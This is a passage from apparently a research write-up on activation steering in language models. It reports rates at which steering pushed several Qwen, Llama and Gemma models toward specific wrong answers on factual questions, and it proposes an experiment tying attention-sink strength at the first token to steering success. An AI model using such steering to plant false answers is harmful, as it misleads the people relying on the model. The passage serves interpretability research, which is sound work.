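The evidence on size is equally indirect. Fonseca Rivera and Africa used steering to push models towards specific wrong answers on 150 factual questions. Before training to detect steering, this worked in 24% of trials with Qwen2.5 7B and 21% with Qwen2.5 32B. The gap between model families was larger, with 33% for Llama 3 8B and 14% for Gemma 2 9B. They didn't relate these rates to sink strength. Incoherent answers under strong steering also lower the success rate, so a low rate doesn't show that a model resists steering.

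No published experiment seems to compare steering the same model with and without position zero, or to relate sink strength to steering success across model sizes. Such an experiment could add one vector to all tokens, to all but the first, and to the first alone, at layers before and after the massive activation forms. If the geometry above is right, leaving out the first token should matter only at the earlier layers. Repeating the test at several sizes within one model family, with steering strength scaled to the median length of the token vectors, would show whether larger models differ.
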